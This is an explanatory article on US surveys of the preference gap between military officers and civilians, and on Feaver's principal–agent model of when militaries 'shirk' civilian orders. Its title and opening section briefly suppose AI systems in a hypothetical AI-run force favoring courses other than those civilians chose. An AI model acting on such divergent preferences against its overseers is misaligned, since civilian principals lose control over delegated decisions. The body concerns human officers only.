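# Surveys of the preference gap between soldiers and civilians, and its counterpart in AI-run forces

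## What a preference gap is and why it matters for civilian control

Civil–military relations is the study of how a country's armed forces, government and public deal with one another, and its central subject is civilian control. A War on the Rocks commentary defines civilian control as a politically accountable civilian authority having the final say on national security and defense policy. A preference gap is the difference between what civilian leaders want done and what the armed force would do if it could decide for itself. Researchers in the United States have estimated this gap since 1976 by asking military officers and civilians the same questions and comparing their answers. The best known of these studies is the Triangle Institute for Security Studies survey of 1998–99. A preference gap could also exist in an AI-run force, a hypothetical military in which AI systems would make most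 operational decisions, because civilians would still be delegating tasks to systems that might favor a different course.

The United States has never had a military coup, but its officials still worry about civilian control. In a 2021 article, the political scientist Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn observe that almost every secretary of defense since the 1940s has taken office fearing that the military had gained too much influence under the previous one. Outright defiance is rare, but *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* (Sulmasy and Yoo, 2007) lists quieter methods that officers can use: leaking a plan to the press, carrying out an order slowly, or overstating how many troops an operation would need and how many casualties it would cause.

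Two older books set the terms of the debate. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that civilians should give officers wide autonomy in military matters, and that a professional officer corps would in return obey and stay out of politics. He thought American liberalism was poorly suited to a long contest with the Soviet Union, and wanted civilians to tolerate, and even adopt, their officers' conservative outlook. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), the sociologist Morris Janowitz wrote that soldiers were, by contrast, coming to resemble a constabulary and would have to absorb many of the values of the society they served. Feaver and Kohn recount in *The Gap* that the end of the Cold War revived the debate. Janowitz's followers complained that the all-volunteer force had drifted to the right of the country, while Huntington's replied that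 a civilian elite had drifted away from both soldiers and the public. Both camps argued mostly from anecdotes, which the Triangle survey was meant to replace with data.

### Feaver's agency theory

Huntington and Janowitz both expected officers to obey out of a sense of professional duty. Huntington's argument is nearly circular, because he defined a professional partly by readiness to obey. His forecast also fared badly, since American society grew more individualistic during the Cold War and the country prevailed anyway. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver kept professional duty as one influence among several and asked when it is in officers' interest to obey.

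Feaver borrowed the framework from economics, where a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out. Civilians delegate to the military because soldiers know more about war and because deciding everything themselves would take too many resources. The soldiers' expertise also puts civilians at a disadvantage. *Agency Theory*, an essay on whether Feaver's model suits African democracies, compares civilians to a car owner who must ask a mechanic which repairs are necessary, even though the mechanic earns more from expensive ones.

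Feaver says a military, as the civilians' agent, can either work or shirk. It works when it does what civilians want, with due effort and skill. It shirks when it pursues its own preference instead, so even an army that campaigns energetically is shirking if its objective is not the one civilians chose. An army also shirks when it takes over decisions that belong to civilians, even if they would have decided the same way. Sulmasy and Yoo cite Feaver's example of the force structure after Vietnam, which relied so heavily on reservists that a president could hardly go to war abroad without calling them up, and therefore had to build public support first. Frank advice is not shirking, even when it changes a president's mind. Feaver holds that civilians "have the right to be wrong", so officers may argue strenuously against a foolish order but must then carry it out.

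The condition for shirking, which Sulmasy and Yoo restate from Feaver's book, fits on one line. Let *W* be the military's payoff from working and *S* its payoff from having its own way. Let *d* be the chance that civilians detect the shirking, *p* the chance that they punish it once they have detected it, and *c* the cost of the punishment to the military. The military shirks when

*S* − *W* > *d* × *p* × *c*

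The left side is the military's gain from disobeying, and the right side is its expected penalty. Economists who use principal–agent models usually assume that a principal who catches an agent disobeying will punish it. Feaver rightly did not assume this, since disciplining a popular general hurts a president politically.

An invented example illustrates the condition. A president wants to send 10,000 peacekeepers abroad, but the army would prefer to send 12,000. Getting its way is worth 6 units to the army. Civilians have an even chance of noticing a slanted estimate (*d* = 0.5) and a 40% chance of punishing it if they notice (*p* = 0.4), in which case the army would lose 50 units. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 = 10. Since 6 is less than 10, the army gives an honest estimate and sends 10,000. Some years later another president also wants to send 10,000, but the army now believes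 that sending fewer than 30,000 would risk disaster, and getting its way is worth 14 units. Monitoring and punishment have not changed, so the expected penalty is still 10 and the army pads its estimate. To restore obedience through monitoring alone, civilians would have to raise the chance of detection above 0.7.

Honor also affects this calculation. Feaver assumes that officers want policies that do not needlessly risk their lives, overwhelming strength on the battlefield, and freedom from interference. He also assumes that they care about honorable service, which includes subordination to civilians. If the officers in the example valued obedience for its own sake at 5 units, their net gain from shirking would fall from 14 to 9, and they would work despite the wide gap.

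Civilians also have choices to make, because monitoring takes time and money. They can rely on what political scientists call fire alarms, meaning journalists and think tanks that report apparent problems, or on police patrols, meaning their own audits and hearings. They can punish the military by cutting budgets or forcing officers to retire. Sulmasy and Yoo point out that civilians who believe the military shares their basic preferences will do little to monitor it. A gap that civilians haven't noticed may therefore do more harm than one they know about.

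### From motive to conduct

In this model a preference gap gives officers a motive to disobey, but whether they act on it depends on the other terms in the condition. Feaver's history of the Cold War illustrates this. As Owens (2003) summarizes it in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, civilian and military preferences were far apart for decades, yet the military worked, because civilians could monitor it fairly easily and officers expected to be punished if they shirked. They had learned to expect this in 1951, when President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur, a war hero far more popular than Truman was. In the 1990s the military shirked more, over intervention in Bosnia and over gay soldiers serving openly. By Feaver's account the gap had widened, but the expected penalty had also dropped, since Bill Clinton was in a weak position to discipline the forces and Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs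 of Staff, was both popular and politically skilled. Because the gap and the expected penalty changed together, the episode cannot show how much of the shirking the gap caused. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares the MacArthur and Powell cases to work out when civilians punish at all, which opinion surveys don't measure.

A failed order also doesn't prove that a gap exists. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, repeats the economist Gordon Tullock's calculation that in a hierarchy of ten levels where each level obeys 90 percent of its orders, the lowest level carries out the leader's wishes only about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). After a botched operation, a president may be unable to tell whether the generals resisted or the order was distorted as it passed down the ranks.

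Wood's cases are also more complicated than a model with one principal and one agent. The Joint Chiefs recommended sending 90,000 more servicemen to Vietnam, but President Johnson wanted a small presence for electoral reasons. The Commandant of the Marine Corps broke with the other chiefs and proposed sending 5,000 Marines, and Johnson accepted his plan. The disagreement gave Johnson an option that a united military would have withheld, so Wood favors more competition among the services. An average across all officers would hide such differences. The president also shares authority with Congress. A service chief who loses an argument in the White House can make it again at a congressional hearing, which may count as shirking toward the president but working for Congress.

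A preference gap can do harm even when nobody disobeys. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) describes political scientist Risa Brooks's work on how governments assess strategy. Brooks expects the best assessments where preferences are close and civilians clearly dominate, and the worst where preferences diverge and the two sides share power. In the planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion, civilians dominated but preferences diverged. According to Brooks, the heavy oversight civilians used to secure compliance also cut short discussion that might have exposed weak plans.

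### Four things that surveys call "the gap"

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from scholars using the word "gap" to mean different things. *Conceptualizing the civil-military gap* (Rahbek-Clemmensen, Archer and colleagues, 2012) found that they use it for differences in culture, demographics, policy preferences and institutional relations. Opinion surveys cover a slightly different set of four subjects, which bear on Feaver's condition in different ways.

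| Subject of comparison | Typical question | Bearing on working and shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Should public libraries remove anti-religious books? | Indirect: values may shape views on policy |
| Party | Which party do you identify with? | Indirect, and dependent on who holds office |
| Use of force | Is this mission worth fighting for, and at what cost in lives? | Direct: disagreement here raises the gain from shirking |
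| Who should decide | Should officers advise on an exit strategy or insist on one? | Alters how much officers value obedience itself |

Only the questions on the use of force measure a preference gap in the strict sense, and they do so imperfectly, because a survey can record that an officer disagrees with civilians without recording how much the officer would risk over it. Party identification, the party a respondent claims or leans toward, is an even looser guide, because an officer may vote for one party and agree with the other about a particular war. RAND's *The Civil-Military Gap in the United States* suggests caution about broad differences in outlook. It found various disagreements between military and civilian respondents, but most disappeared when it compared only attitudes that matter for civilian control and military effectiveness.

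Beliefs about authority should be considered separately from policy views because they can weaken civilian control even when soldiers and civilians agree on policy. Officers who think the military is entitled to the final say on an operation may press for that authority even when they and the president want the same operation. The study *Twice the Citizen* links such beliefs to a sense of superiority over civilians. It distinguishes between bypassing civilian leaders to appeal to the public, insisting that those leaders follow military advice, and seeking policy areas that the military would run itself.

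### Which civilians?

The size of a preference gap depends as much on which civilians are surveyed as on the officers. Feaver and Kohn polled officers whom the services had picked out for advancement, influential civilians, and the general public. On social values, the officers were considerably more conservative than the influential civilians but somewhat less conservative than the public. The choice of civilians mattered far less for party affiliation, because both civilian groups split about evenly while the officers were heavily Republican. The public was more willing than the officers to accept casualties in peacekeeping and similar missions, contrary to what many policymakers had assumed.

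There are good reasons to compare the military with either civilian elites or the general public. Feaver and his colleague Christopher Gelpi preferred elites because they are the people most likely to influence foreign policy. *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?* compared 470 active-duty officers with a representative sample of Americans to test the old presumption that a liberal society and a conservative military hold different basic beliefs about foreign policy. The military sample can vary too. *Officers and civilians*, by Garnett, Leuprecht and Caal-Lam, compared survey responses from more than 1,000 alumni of Canada's military colleges with those of the general population. The graduates took more interest in politics than comparable civilians and were no more satisfied with Canadian democracy.

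The principals in Feaver's theory are the elected officials and their appointees who give the military its orders, a small group that changes with elections. Neither elite nor public samples quite match this group. Elite samples usually include some officials, but also professors, editors and business leaders who have no authority over the military. Suppose officers score 60 on a 100-point scale of willingness to use force, one president scores 65 and the next scores 30. On inauguration day, the gap that matters for control grows from 5 points to 30 and changes direction, though no officer's opinion has changed and a survey of the public or business leaders might show no difference.

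A gap of any size can come from selection, socialization or both. Selection means that certain kinds of people join the military, stay in it and win promotion, while socialization means that training and service change people. Officers lean Republican, for example, and Blankshain notes that service may turn people into Republicans, Republicans may be more likely to join, or some other trait, such as sex or home region, may be associated with both. The cause affects what civilians can do about the gap. The political scientist Eric Nordlinger reasoned that soldiers who do not differ significantly from civilians have no reason to challenge them, which is an argument for recruiting a more representative force. Blankshain notes that this argument assumes joining the military does not change recruits' interests.

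## Holsti's surveys of American leaders, 1976 to 1996

The political scientists Ole Holsti of Duke University and James Rosenau of the University of Southern California began surveying American leaders in 1976 to find out what lessons those leaders had drawn from the Vietnam War. They included military officers as one occupation among many and were not looking for a gap between soldiers and civilians. They repeated the survey every four years until 1996. The results cover most of the first 25 years of the all-volunteer force, which dates from 1973, and later arguments about officers' politics usually start from them.

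Holsti and Rosenau (1978) describe the first round in *Cold War Axioms in the Post-Vietnam Era*. In February 1976 they mailed a 235-item questionnaire to 4,290 people, with a second mailing two months later to those who had not replied. About half the names came from *Who's Who in America*. That directory lists many business executives and academics but few people from some other groups, so they took the remaining names from specialized directories of military officers, diplomats, union officials, clergy, journalists and politicians, among others. The questionnaire was returned by 2,282 people (53 percent), including 500 military officers.

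Urben (2025), in *Politicization of the Military*, describes Holsti's officers as students at the war colleges, where the services send people they expect to promote to senior rank. The archive record of the data, *Foreign Policy Leadership Project, 1976-1996* (Holsti and Rosenau, 1999), lists the National War College and the Defense Department among the sources and notes that the mix of respondents varied from one round to the next. The number of officers probably fell after 1976. The 1988 questionnaire was to go to 2,200 leaders, about half the 1976 figure, according to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. With 500 officers, a result of 33 percent has a margin of error of about four points either way, and with 150 it would be between seven and eight. Chance could therefore explain a change of three or four points between rounds, but not a change of thirty.

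The questions also changed to cover current crises, such as the Iran hostages in the 1980 round, the bombing of the Marines in Beirut in the 1984 round and the deployment to Bosnia in the 1996 round. Only the items Holsti and Rosenau repeated, on goals such as defending allies and strengthening the United Nations, can show a trend.

Of the 1,782 civilians who replied in 1976, 565 were educators and only 110 were public officials. The response rate among political leaders, 48 percent, was one of the lowest. Educators and journalists usually disagreed with officers the most and business executives the least, so a sample with more executives and fewer educators would have produced a smaller gap.

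### What officers believed in 1976

Holsti and Rosenau scored most answers from +2 (strong agreement) to −2 (strong disagreement) and compared the average for each occupation. Officers and business executives believed most firmly in the domino theory, the idea that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbors, and were the most likely to treat any communist gain as an American loss. Educators and people in the media, on balance, rejected both ideas. Officers disagreed most strongly with the suggestion that military advice carried too much weight in foreign policy.

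Other answers fit the stereotype less well. Every occupational group, including the military, moderately agreed that military power was becoming less effective in foreign affairs, and all of them thought the Soviet Union was expansionist. Educators and labor leaders strongly agreed that the United States had a moral obligation to prevent the destruction of Israel, but officers and executives were lukewarm. Holsti and Rosenau suggested that the officers and executives were thinking about Middle Eastern oil.

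The sharpest division was over Vietnam. Respondents reported whether they had favored military victory, complete withdrawal, or something in between, both early in the war and toward its end. Among officers, those who had favored victory at both points outnumbered those who had favored withdrawal at both points by more than 20 to 1, while among educators the withdrawal group was larger by 4 to 1. These answers come closer than most to a preference gap in the strict sense, but respondents gave them from memory after the war was lost, and some may have remembered their earlier views as more consistent than they were.

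### The party series

In 1976 a third of the officers called themselves Republicans, and independents were the largest group at 46 percent. By 1996, 67 percent were Republicans and 22 percent independents, according to *A Politicized Military?*, which summarizes Holsti's findings in The Wilson Quarterly. Feaver and Kohn extended the series with the Triangle survey of 1998–99, in which Republican officers outnumbered Democrats eight to one.

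| Officers' party identification | 1976 (Holsti) | 1996 (Holsti) | 1998–99 (Triangle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 33% | 67% | 64% |
| Independent | 46% | 22% | 27%, including those who named no party |
| Democrat | under 17% | about 7% | 8% |

The first two figures for Democrats follow from Urben's account, in which fewer than half of the officers identified with a party in 1976 and 74 percent did in 1996. The Republican share rose 34 points while the independent share fell 24, so the Republican gain cannot have come from independents alone. Holsti surveyed different groups of officers rather than following individuals, so these net changes cannot show how many people changed party.

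Between 1996 and the Triangle survey, the Republican share seems to fall and the independent share to recover, but much of this probably comes from comparing two different samples. The Triangle survey's independent share of 27 percent includes officers who named no party. Counting everyone outside the 74 percent who were partisans the same way gives 26 percent for 1996. The two surveys also reached different officers. Holsti's were at war colleges, but the Triangle sample, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Military-Civilian Gap*, combined officers selected for staff colleges, which come earlier in a career, with those selected for war colleges and new generals and admirals. This matters because Feaver and Kohn found that the lowest-ranking officers they surveyed held opinions closer to those of civilian elites than senior officers did.

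Suppose that 70 percent of war-college officers and 60 percent of staff-college officers are Republicans, and that neither figure changes. A survey of the war colleges alone would find 70 percent. A later survey drawing equally on both would find 65 percent, an apparent fall of five points although nobody had changed party. The joined series therefore cannot show how the Republican share changed between 1996 and 1999. Holsti's own surveys show that the share doubled after 1976, even without the Triangle figure.

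Accounts of the series also disagree about the share of independents in 1976. Peabody (2001), in *The "Crisis" in American Civil-Military Relations*, cites the Triangle study as showing that independents fell from 54 to 28 percent, which would make them a majority in 1976 rather than just the largest group. The higher number may include everyone who named neither major party, though Peabody does not explain it. The Republican figures are the same in both accounts.

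### Ideology and policy

Officers' views on policy changed less than their party affiliations. The share calling themselves "somewhat liberal" fell from 14 percent in 1976 to 3 percent in 1996, but the share calling themselves "very conservative" also fell, from a peak of 17 percent in 1984 to 10 percent in 1996. The Wilson Quarterly reports that officers were much more conservative than civilian leaders on social issues such as gay rights, but only somewhat more conservative on economics.

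Civilian leaders and officers converged on some questions. In 1976, 64 percent of civilian leaders and 56 percent of officers thought it vital to enlist the United Nations in settling international disputes. Twenty years later, about 77 percent of both groups did. But on a similar-sounding question in 1996, 57 percent of civilians and only 40 percent of officers considered "fostering international cooperation" very important, and support for that goal had been declining. Since the groups differed by 17 points on this question and not at all on the other, neither question alone is a good measure of how far apart they were on foreign policy.

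Because the results were mixed, summaries of the article can seem to contradict each other. Holsti (1998), in *A Widening Gap between the U.S. Military and Civilian Society?*, concluded that the ideological distance had grown significantly, largely because officers increasingly identified as conservative Republicans. The Wilson Quarterly emphasized that he had found no consistent evidence of widening gaps on particular policies. Both statements can be true, and the second matters more for civilian control. Holsti still found the partisanship worrying and thought it probably had no precedent in American history. He considered most of the proposed remedies impractical, including bringing back conscription and reviving officer training at elite universities.

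Joseph Collins, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote to the journal that had published Holsti's article, disputing that the gap was growing in some of the areas Holsti had described. His letter and Holsti's reply appear in *Civil-Military Relations* (Collins and Holsti, 1999). The survey figures offer some support to each position. Party identification and the near-disappearance of liberal officers support Holsti's claim of a widening gap, while the United Nations question and the decline in "very conservative" officers count against a general widening. Kohn was also cautious, saying that there was no direct evidence of a widening gap, according to the Duke Chronicle's *study finds growing military civilian gap* (1999), whose title implies the opposite.

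### Why officers became Republicans

Feaver and Kohn name several causes of the shift. One is the fallout from Vietnam, a defeat that the military still blamed partly on civilian micromanagement. Another is that Democrats abandoned the military and Republicans embraced it. Feaver and Kohn also cite President Reagan's military build-up and a rise during the 1980s in the number of young people who identified as Republicans and wanted to join the forces.

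The last of these cannot explain much of Holsti's series. Officers usually reach a war college after about sixteen to twenty years of service, so a lieutenant commissioned in 1984 would have arrived around 2000 or later, after the final survey in 1996. If Holsti's officers were mainly war-college students, most of the 1996 respondents had joined before Reagan took office. The young Republicans of the 1980s could have affected the Triangle sample, which included more junior officers. The earlier rise must have come mostly from officers changing their allegiance while serving, or from Republicans being more likely than others to stay and be promoted. Surveys that sample a new group each time cannot distinguish between these two causes.

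The timing of the surveys also offers a partial test of the Vietnam and Reagan explanations. The 1980 questionnaire asked about that year's Moscow Olympics, before Reagan was president, so his build-up cannot have caused any increase already visible in that round. The 1976 answers complicate the Vietnam explanation, because far more officers had supported the war throughout than had consistently criticized it, yet two-thirds of all officers were not Republicans. Supporting the war evidently did not make an officer a Republican at that point. If Vietnam mattered, it probably did so later, once officers associated the Democrats with opposition to the military.

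The effect of the parties' changing positions is harder to isolate, because every officer lived through the change at the same time. The questionnaires recorded each respondent's party and military service, so a researcher could use civilians as a comparison group and check whether those who shared officers' views on defense became Republicans at the same rate. If they did, the officers' shift would reflect how Americans generally were sorting themselves between the parties, and military life would explain little of it.

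Pew Research Center's *Independents Drive New Hampshire Poll Shifts*, which also discusses the civil–military debate, makes a similar comparison using demographics. High-income white Christian men, the group that dominated the senior ranks, were also moving toward the Republicans. Among those in the top 4 percent of household income, 34 percent were Republicans in 1976–78, and among those in the top 6 percent, 47 percent were in 1999. Pew concluded that this trend might account for much of the officers' shift, though clearly not all. "Much" is generous, because the Republican share rose 13 points among these men and 34 among officers, which leaves more than half of the officers' change unexplained even if every officer had belonged to the group.

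Pew also disputed Feaver and Kohn's suggestion that officers were probably the most solidly Republican professionals in the country. In its 1997 poll, Republicans outnumbered Democrats ten to one among chief executives, a higher ratio than among the Triangle officers. The correction is fair, but it does not explain why officers had changed since 1976. A Republican officer corps also raises a concern that Republican executives do not, because a president depends on officers to carry out orders.

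Pew also suggested that officers were Republicans out of self-interest. Republicans had supported defense spending for a generation, and in 1999 their leaders in Congress were taking credit for a military pay raise. Neither party series can test this, because a person's party does not show why they chose it. Feaver and Kohn replied that the motive did not matter, because civilians would trust officers' advice less if they came to see the armed forces as one more interest group. But they conceded that their survey had asked no other questions about partisanship, so they could not say whether the 64 percent who identified as Republicans were more politically active than earlier officers.

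## The Triangle Institute survey of 1998–99: values and views of civilian society

Holsti's surveys compared officers with other American leaders, so they could not show how much either group's views differed from those of ordinary citizens. Feaver and Kohn surveyed the general public as well. They directed the Project on the Gap Between the Military and Civilian Society for the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, which brings together scholars from Duke and two other North Carolina universities. The Smith Richardson Foundation paid for the project. Officials were already worried about such a gap. In a 1997 speech at Yale, Defense Secretary William Cohen had described "a chasm developing between the military and civilian worlds". Feaver and Kohn wanted to know what the gap consisted of, what was shaping it, and what it meant for military effectiveness and for cooperation between officers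 and civilians.

### The three samples

About two dozen scholars worked on the project, including Holsti, who joined in 1997 according to The Duke Chronicle. They surveyed some 4,900 elite officers, influential civilians and members of the general public. The questions covered defense and foreign policy, social and moral issues, and relations between officers and civilian policymakers.

Officers and the civilian elite filled in written questionnaires, but the public answered by telephone. This could distort comparisons with the public on sensitive subjects, because people tend to give the answer that looks good instead of the true one (social desirability bias), and this tendency is usually stronger when another person is listening. Some members of the public may have sounded more tolerant of gay soldiers on the phone than they would have on paper. Comparing officers with the civilian elite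 avoids this problem, though people who return a long questionnaire may still differ from those who don't. RAND researchers who reanalyzed the Triangle data in 2007 examined response rates, the representativeness of the sample and differences in survey administration as issues that could affect the conclusions.

The survey's most important limit is that Feaver and Kohn left out enlisted personnel and every officer whom the services had not marked for advancement. This is sensible for a study of civilian control, since the generals who will one day advise presidents come from the group they sampled, but the results do not describe the armed forces as a whole. The Army officer Hooker (2003), in *Soldiers of the State*, complained that scholars write "the military" when they mean the officer corps, and "the officer corps" when they mean a few leaders at the top. Feaver and Kohn make this slip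 themselves when they call their respondents "servicemen". The distinction matters because, as Hooker reports, a companion study by the sociologist David Segal and colleagues found that most new recruits were not Republicans, and that recruits were less Republican than people of the same age who went to college.

### Social issues

Officers stood between the civilian elite and the public on social values overall, but their answers to individual questions pointed in different directions. On free speech they were very liberal. 94 percent opposed removing pro-communist books from public libraries, 89 percent opposed removing anti-religious books, and 82 percent opposed removing books favorable to homosexuality. Feaver and Kohn judged that a random sample of Americans would support free speech less. Schooling probably explains part of the difference, because the officers were highly educated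 and educated people tend to be more tolerant of controversial books.

The same officers were more conservative than both civilian groups on whether gay and lesbian soldiers should serve openly. Seventy-six percent of officers opposed it, while more than half of the civilian elite and more than half of the public favored it, so opposition was more than 26 points higher among officers than in either civilian group. Slightly more than a quarter of officers said they would leave the service if the policy changed. Only 6 percent said they would leave if women served in ground combat, although officers as a group opposed expanding women's combat roles. Officers could say they would resign without having to follow through, so these figures are a better guide to how strongly they felt than to how many would have left.

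The question of gay people serving in the military also differed from most of the other social questions because President Clinton had recently tried to change the policy. An officer who disagrees with civilians about who may serve may have to carry out an unwelcome order, which is not true of a disagreement about library books.

Some press coverage emphasized officers' liberal answers. The Christian Science Monitor's *America's military* (2000) reported that 69 percent of officers favored strict handgun controls, compared with 56 percent of the public. It also reported that 65 percent of officers would leave abortion decisions to women and their doctors, while 57 percent of the public wanted abortion to remain legal in most circumstances. The figures for the public came from other polls with different wording. Someone who wants abortion to be legal in most circumstances might still object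 to leaving every decision to a woman and her doctor. The comparison on censorship is weaker still, because it compared officers' views on public libraries with answers to a Pew question about banning "books containing dangerous ideas" from public school libraries. Many people who would let adults read anything would restrict what children can borrow. The 13-point difference on handguns is easier to believe, but it would be more convincing if both groups had answered the same question.

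### Religion, trust and civilian morals

Officers and the civilian elite answered the same questions, and their answers to several were fairly close. The table gives some of the figures that Feaver and Kohn published.

| Answer | Officers | Civilian elite | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted | 65% | 60% | +5 |
| The Bible is the inspired word of God and literally true | 18% | 11% | +7 |
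| The Bible is the inspired word of God but not literally true throughout | 48% | 34% | +14 |
| The Bible is a book of myths and legends | 3% | 7% | −4 |
| Redressing historical discrimination is at least an "important" role for the military | 14% | 23% | −9 |

Feaver and Kohn found that officers and influential civilians prayed and attended services about equally often, although some commentators had claimed that the military was far more religious than the rest of the country. The two groups differed more over the Bible and how much faith mattered in everyday life. Feaver and Kohn called these differences "not strikingly large", which seems too mild. The two answers that treat the Bible as God's word together drew 66 percent of officers and 45 percent of the civilian elite, a gap of 21 points. The armed forces had a denominational mix similar to that of the American population, but with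 more Catholics and fewer Jews.

One of the widest gaps between officers and the public was in how much they trusted other people. Nearly two-thirds of officers thought that most people can be trusted, while a similar majority of the public thought that "you can't be too careful". The civilian elite sided with the officers, so the gap probably has more to do with education and social standing than with military life. Officers also had more confidence in government institutions than civilians did, although they criticized the quality of political leaders and were hostile toward the media.

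Officers were very pessimistic about the moral health of civilian society and strongly believed that it would be better off if it adopted military ways. The civilian elite shared their pessimism but firmly rejected the idea that the military had a role in civic renewal. Peabody describes the officers' attitude more harshly, as hostility and a sense of superiority toward a society in "moral decay".

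Of the findings on values, this one bears most clearly on civilian control, because officers who feel morally superior to civilians may value obeying them less. But the survey did not show that officers valued obedience less, and their confidence in government institutions suggests that many did not. The survey also took place in 1998–99, when Congress impeached and tried President Clinton on charges arising from an affair, which may have made people in every group gloomier than usual about the nation's morals. As late as 2021, *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint*, which surveyed more than 1,200 officers about their own service and the American public, found "remarkably little scholarship" on how military personnel see either.

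The team found little evidence of civilian hostility toward the military. Only 7 percent of the civilian elite considered redressing historical discrimination a "very important" military role, although conservative commentators had accused that elite of using the armed forces as a laboratory for social change. About a third of elite civilians who had never served thought the cultural gap hurt military effectiveness, as did slightly more than a third of officers. Feaver did not want the gap closed everywhere, telling the Chronicle that "not all gaps are bad and not all convergences are good."

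### Background, rank and personal contact

The officers were disproportionately male, white, Catholic and highly educated, so part of the gap could reflect their backgrounds. Researchers can check this by comparing officers with civilians who have the same characteristics. Suppose 70 percent of officers and 40 percent of civilians hold some opinion, but 55 percent of civilians with a typical officer's background hold it. Background then accounts for 15 points of the 30-point gap, and something else must explain the rest. Feaver and Kohn found that differences of opinion persisted after they controlled for demographics. They suggested that the military may attract and promote people with a certain outlook.

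That is a reasonable guess, but the controls cannot confirm it. Two white Catholic men with master's degrees may have grown up in different regions, and one may come from a military family. If one has also spent fifteen years in the Army, his service may have changed his views. Matching the men on sex, race, religion and education removes none of these differences.

Selective promotion would also explain why junior officers' opinions were closer to the civilian elite's than senior officers' were. A gradual change in officers' views over a long career would explain it too, as would the early departure of those who did not fit in. The difference could also be generational, since the senior officers had joined years earlier and grown up in a different political climate.

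Another part of the project examined people who had not yet begun their careers. In *The Civilian-Military Gap and Professional Military Education at the Precommissioning Level*, Snider, Priest and Lewis (2001) compared the attitudes of students at civilian colleges with those of students at the military academies and in the Reserve Officer Training Corps (ROTC), which trains officers at ordinary colleges. They called the study limited because it covered only attitudes toward American society, military professionalism and civil–military relations. Studying students is useful because a gap between them cannot result from decades in uniform, although a few years at an academy could already have had some effect.

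The gap in opinion closely tracked whether civilians had personal connections to the military, and those connections were becoming rarer as the generations that had fought in the Second World War and Korea died. The gap could therefore widen even if no officer's opinion changed, because fewer civilians would know someone who had served. Congress was losing veterans too. For the first 75 years of the twentieth century, veterans were more common in Congress than among Americans of comparable age, but by the mid-1990s they were less common there than in the population at large. This had not yet affected how Congress voted.

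### Newspapers, fiction and military schools

Many officers thought the press was hostile to them. Wiegand and Paletz (2001) tested this belief in *The elite media and the military-civilian culture gap* by analyzing three civilian and three military newspapers from the last six months of 1998. They found both kinds of newspaper more varied than they had expected. Feaver and Kohn report that in the major dailies, positive stories about the armed forces outnumbered negative ones by more than two to one. The count weakens the charge of general hostility, but it is a limited measure of influence because one front-page scandal may affect readers more than two approving stories on inside pages. The study also did not cover television, from which many Americans got their news.

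Popular fiction and film were less even-handed. Thrillers such as *Executive Orders* contrast tough, honorable officers with weak politicians and a greedy civilian culture, but more literary works, such as *Catch-22* and Stanley Kubrick's war films, tend to make the military look worse than the civilians.

Feaver and Kohn were more critical of the military's own schools. They concluded that the academies and war colleges did not give officers a coherent understanding of American society or of the tradition of civil–military relations, and that military education sometimes accentuated the differences. They wanted the schools to teach civil–military relations at every stage of an officer's career, and more officers to spend time in civilian workplaces, as a new Marine Corps program allowed. These remedies would work best if training and service had produced the gap. If the cause was mainly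 the type of person who joins and wins promotion, as they also suspected, new courses would do less than changes in recruitment and promotion. They also proposed reviewing the whole personnel system and expanding ROTC immediately.

### Whether the gap matters

Most officials dismissed the findings. In *Why the Gap Matters*, published in The National Interest, the political scientist Eliot Cohen writes that even people who had raised the alarm reacted with irritation. William Cohen, who had spoken at Yale of a chasm, now replied that the military's higher standards were a strength that Americans valued. Feaver and Kohn answered three versions of the view that concern about the gap was unwarranted.

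In one version, Hooker traces such divisions to the colonial militias and argues that they have a purpose. An army has to get soldiers to face death, so it must put the group before the individual, and polls showing high public confidence in the military suggest that civilians accept this. Feaver and Kohn agreed that the tension was old but thought the circumstances were new. The United States had never before kept a large professional force in peacetime, and without the Soviet threat, civilian and military leaders had less reason to settle their differences. The political scientist Michael Desch similarly argued that civilian control works best when foreign dangers keep the military's attention abroad, though Peabody objects that Desch offered only anecdotes. Feaver and Kohn's reply depended on a period of calm that ended in September 2001, less than two years after they announced their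 results.

A second version is that the armed forces had more serious problems, such as recruiting and retaining people, modernizing equipment, and carrying out more missions than their budget allowed. Feaver and Kohn conceded that the gap was not the main cause of any of these, but they expected it to make recruiting harder because fewer young people had relatives who had served and could encourage them to join. This may be true, but it concerns personal ties rather than opinions. Even if officers and civilians agreed on every social question in the survey, recruiters would still have to persuade teenagers who had never met a soldier.

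The political scientists David Tarr and Peter Roman supplied the basis for a third version, in which civilian and military leaders at the top of government set their differences aside and work together amicably. Feaver and Kohn replied that this cooperation could not make up for distrust of civilians in the lower ranks. Their concern is reasonable, since some of today's majors will be generals in fifteen years. But it is in tension with their own finding that senior officers' opinions differed most from those of the civilian elite, because these same officers had learned to work with civilian leaders. A gap in general opinions is therefore a poor predictor of conflict.

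Hooker also accuses scholars of exaggerating the gap. Military families live off base, reservists work in thousands of towns, and some soldiers hold second jobs in private companies, so the forces are hardly isolated. The remaining differences in values are differences of degree, no wider than those between coast and heartland or between social classes. This is a good reason to doubt that the values gap was abnormal, although soldiers, unlike people in the heartland, must obey the group they differ from. Hooker goes too far in describing senior officers as significantly more liberal than society on social issues. That fits their answers about library books, but they were much more conservative than the public about gay people serving in the military.

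Hooker's best evidence is what civilians achieved under Clinton. They cut the forces below the level that Powell had recommended, kept troops in Bosnia beyond the original deadline and put off modernization to pay for operations that the Joint Chiefs often opposed. The chiefs argued their case and then complied. The exception was the policy on gay service members, where the values gap was wide and the military largely got its way. Clinton had promised to let gay people serve openly but settled for a compromise that required them to keep their sexuality secret. Congress also opposed his plan and wrote restrictions into law, so the officers were only partly responsible for the outcome.

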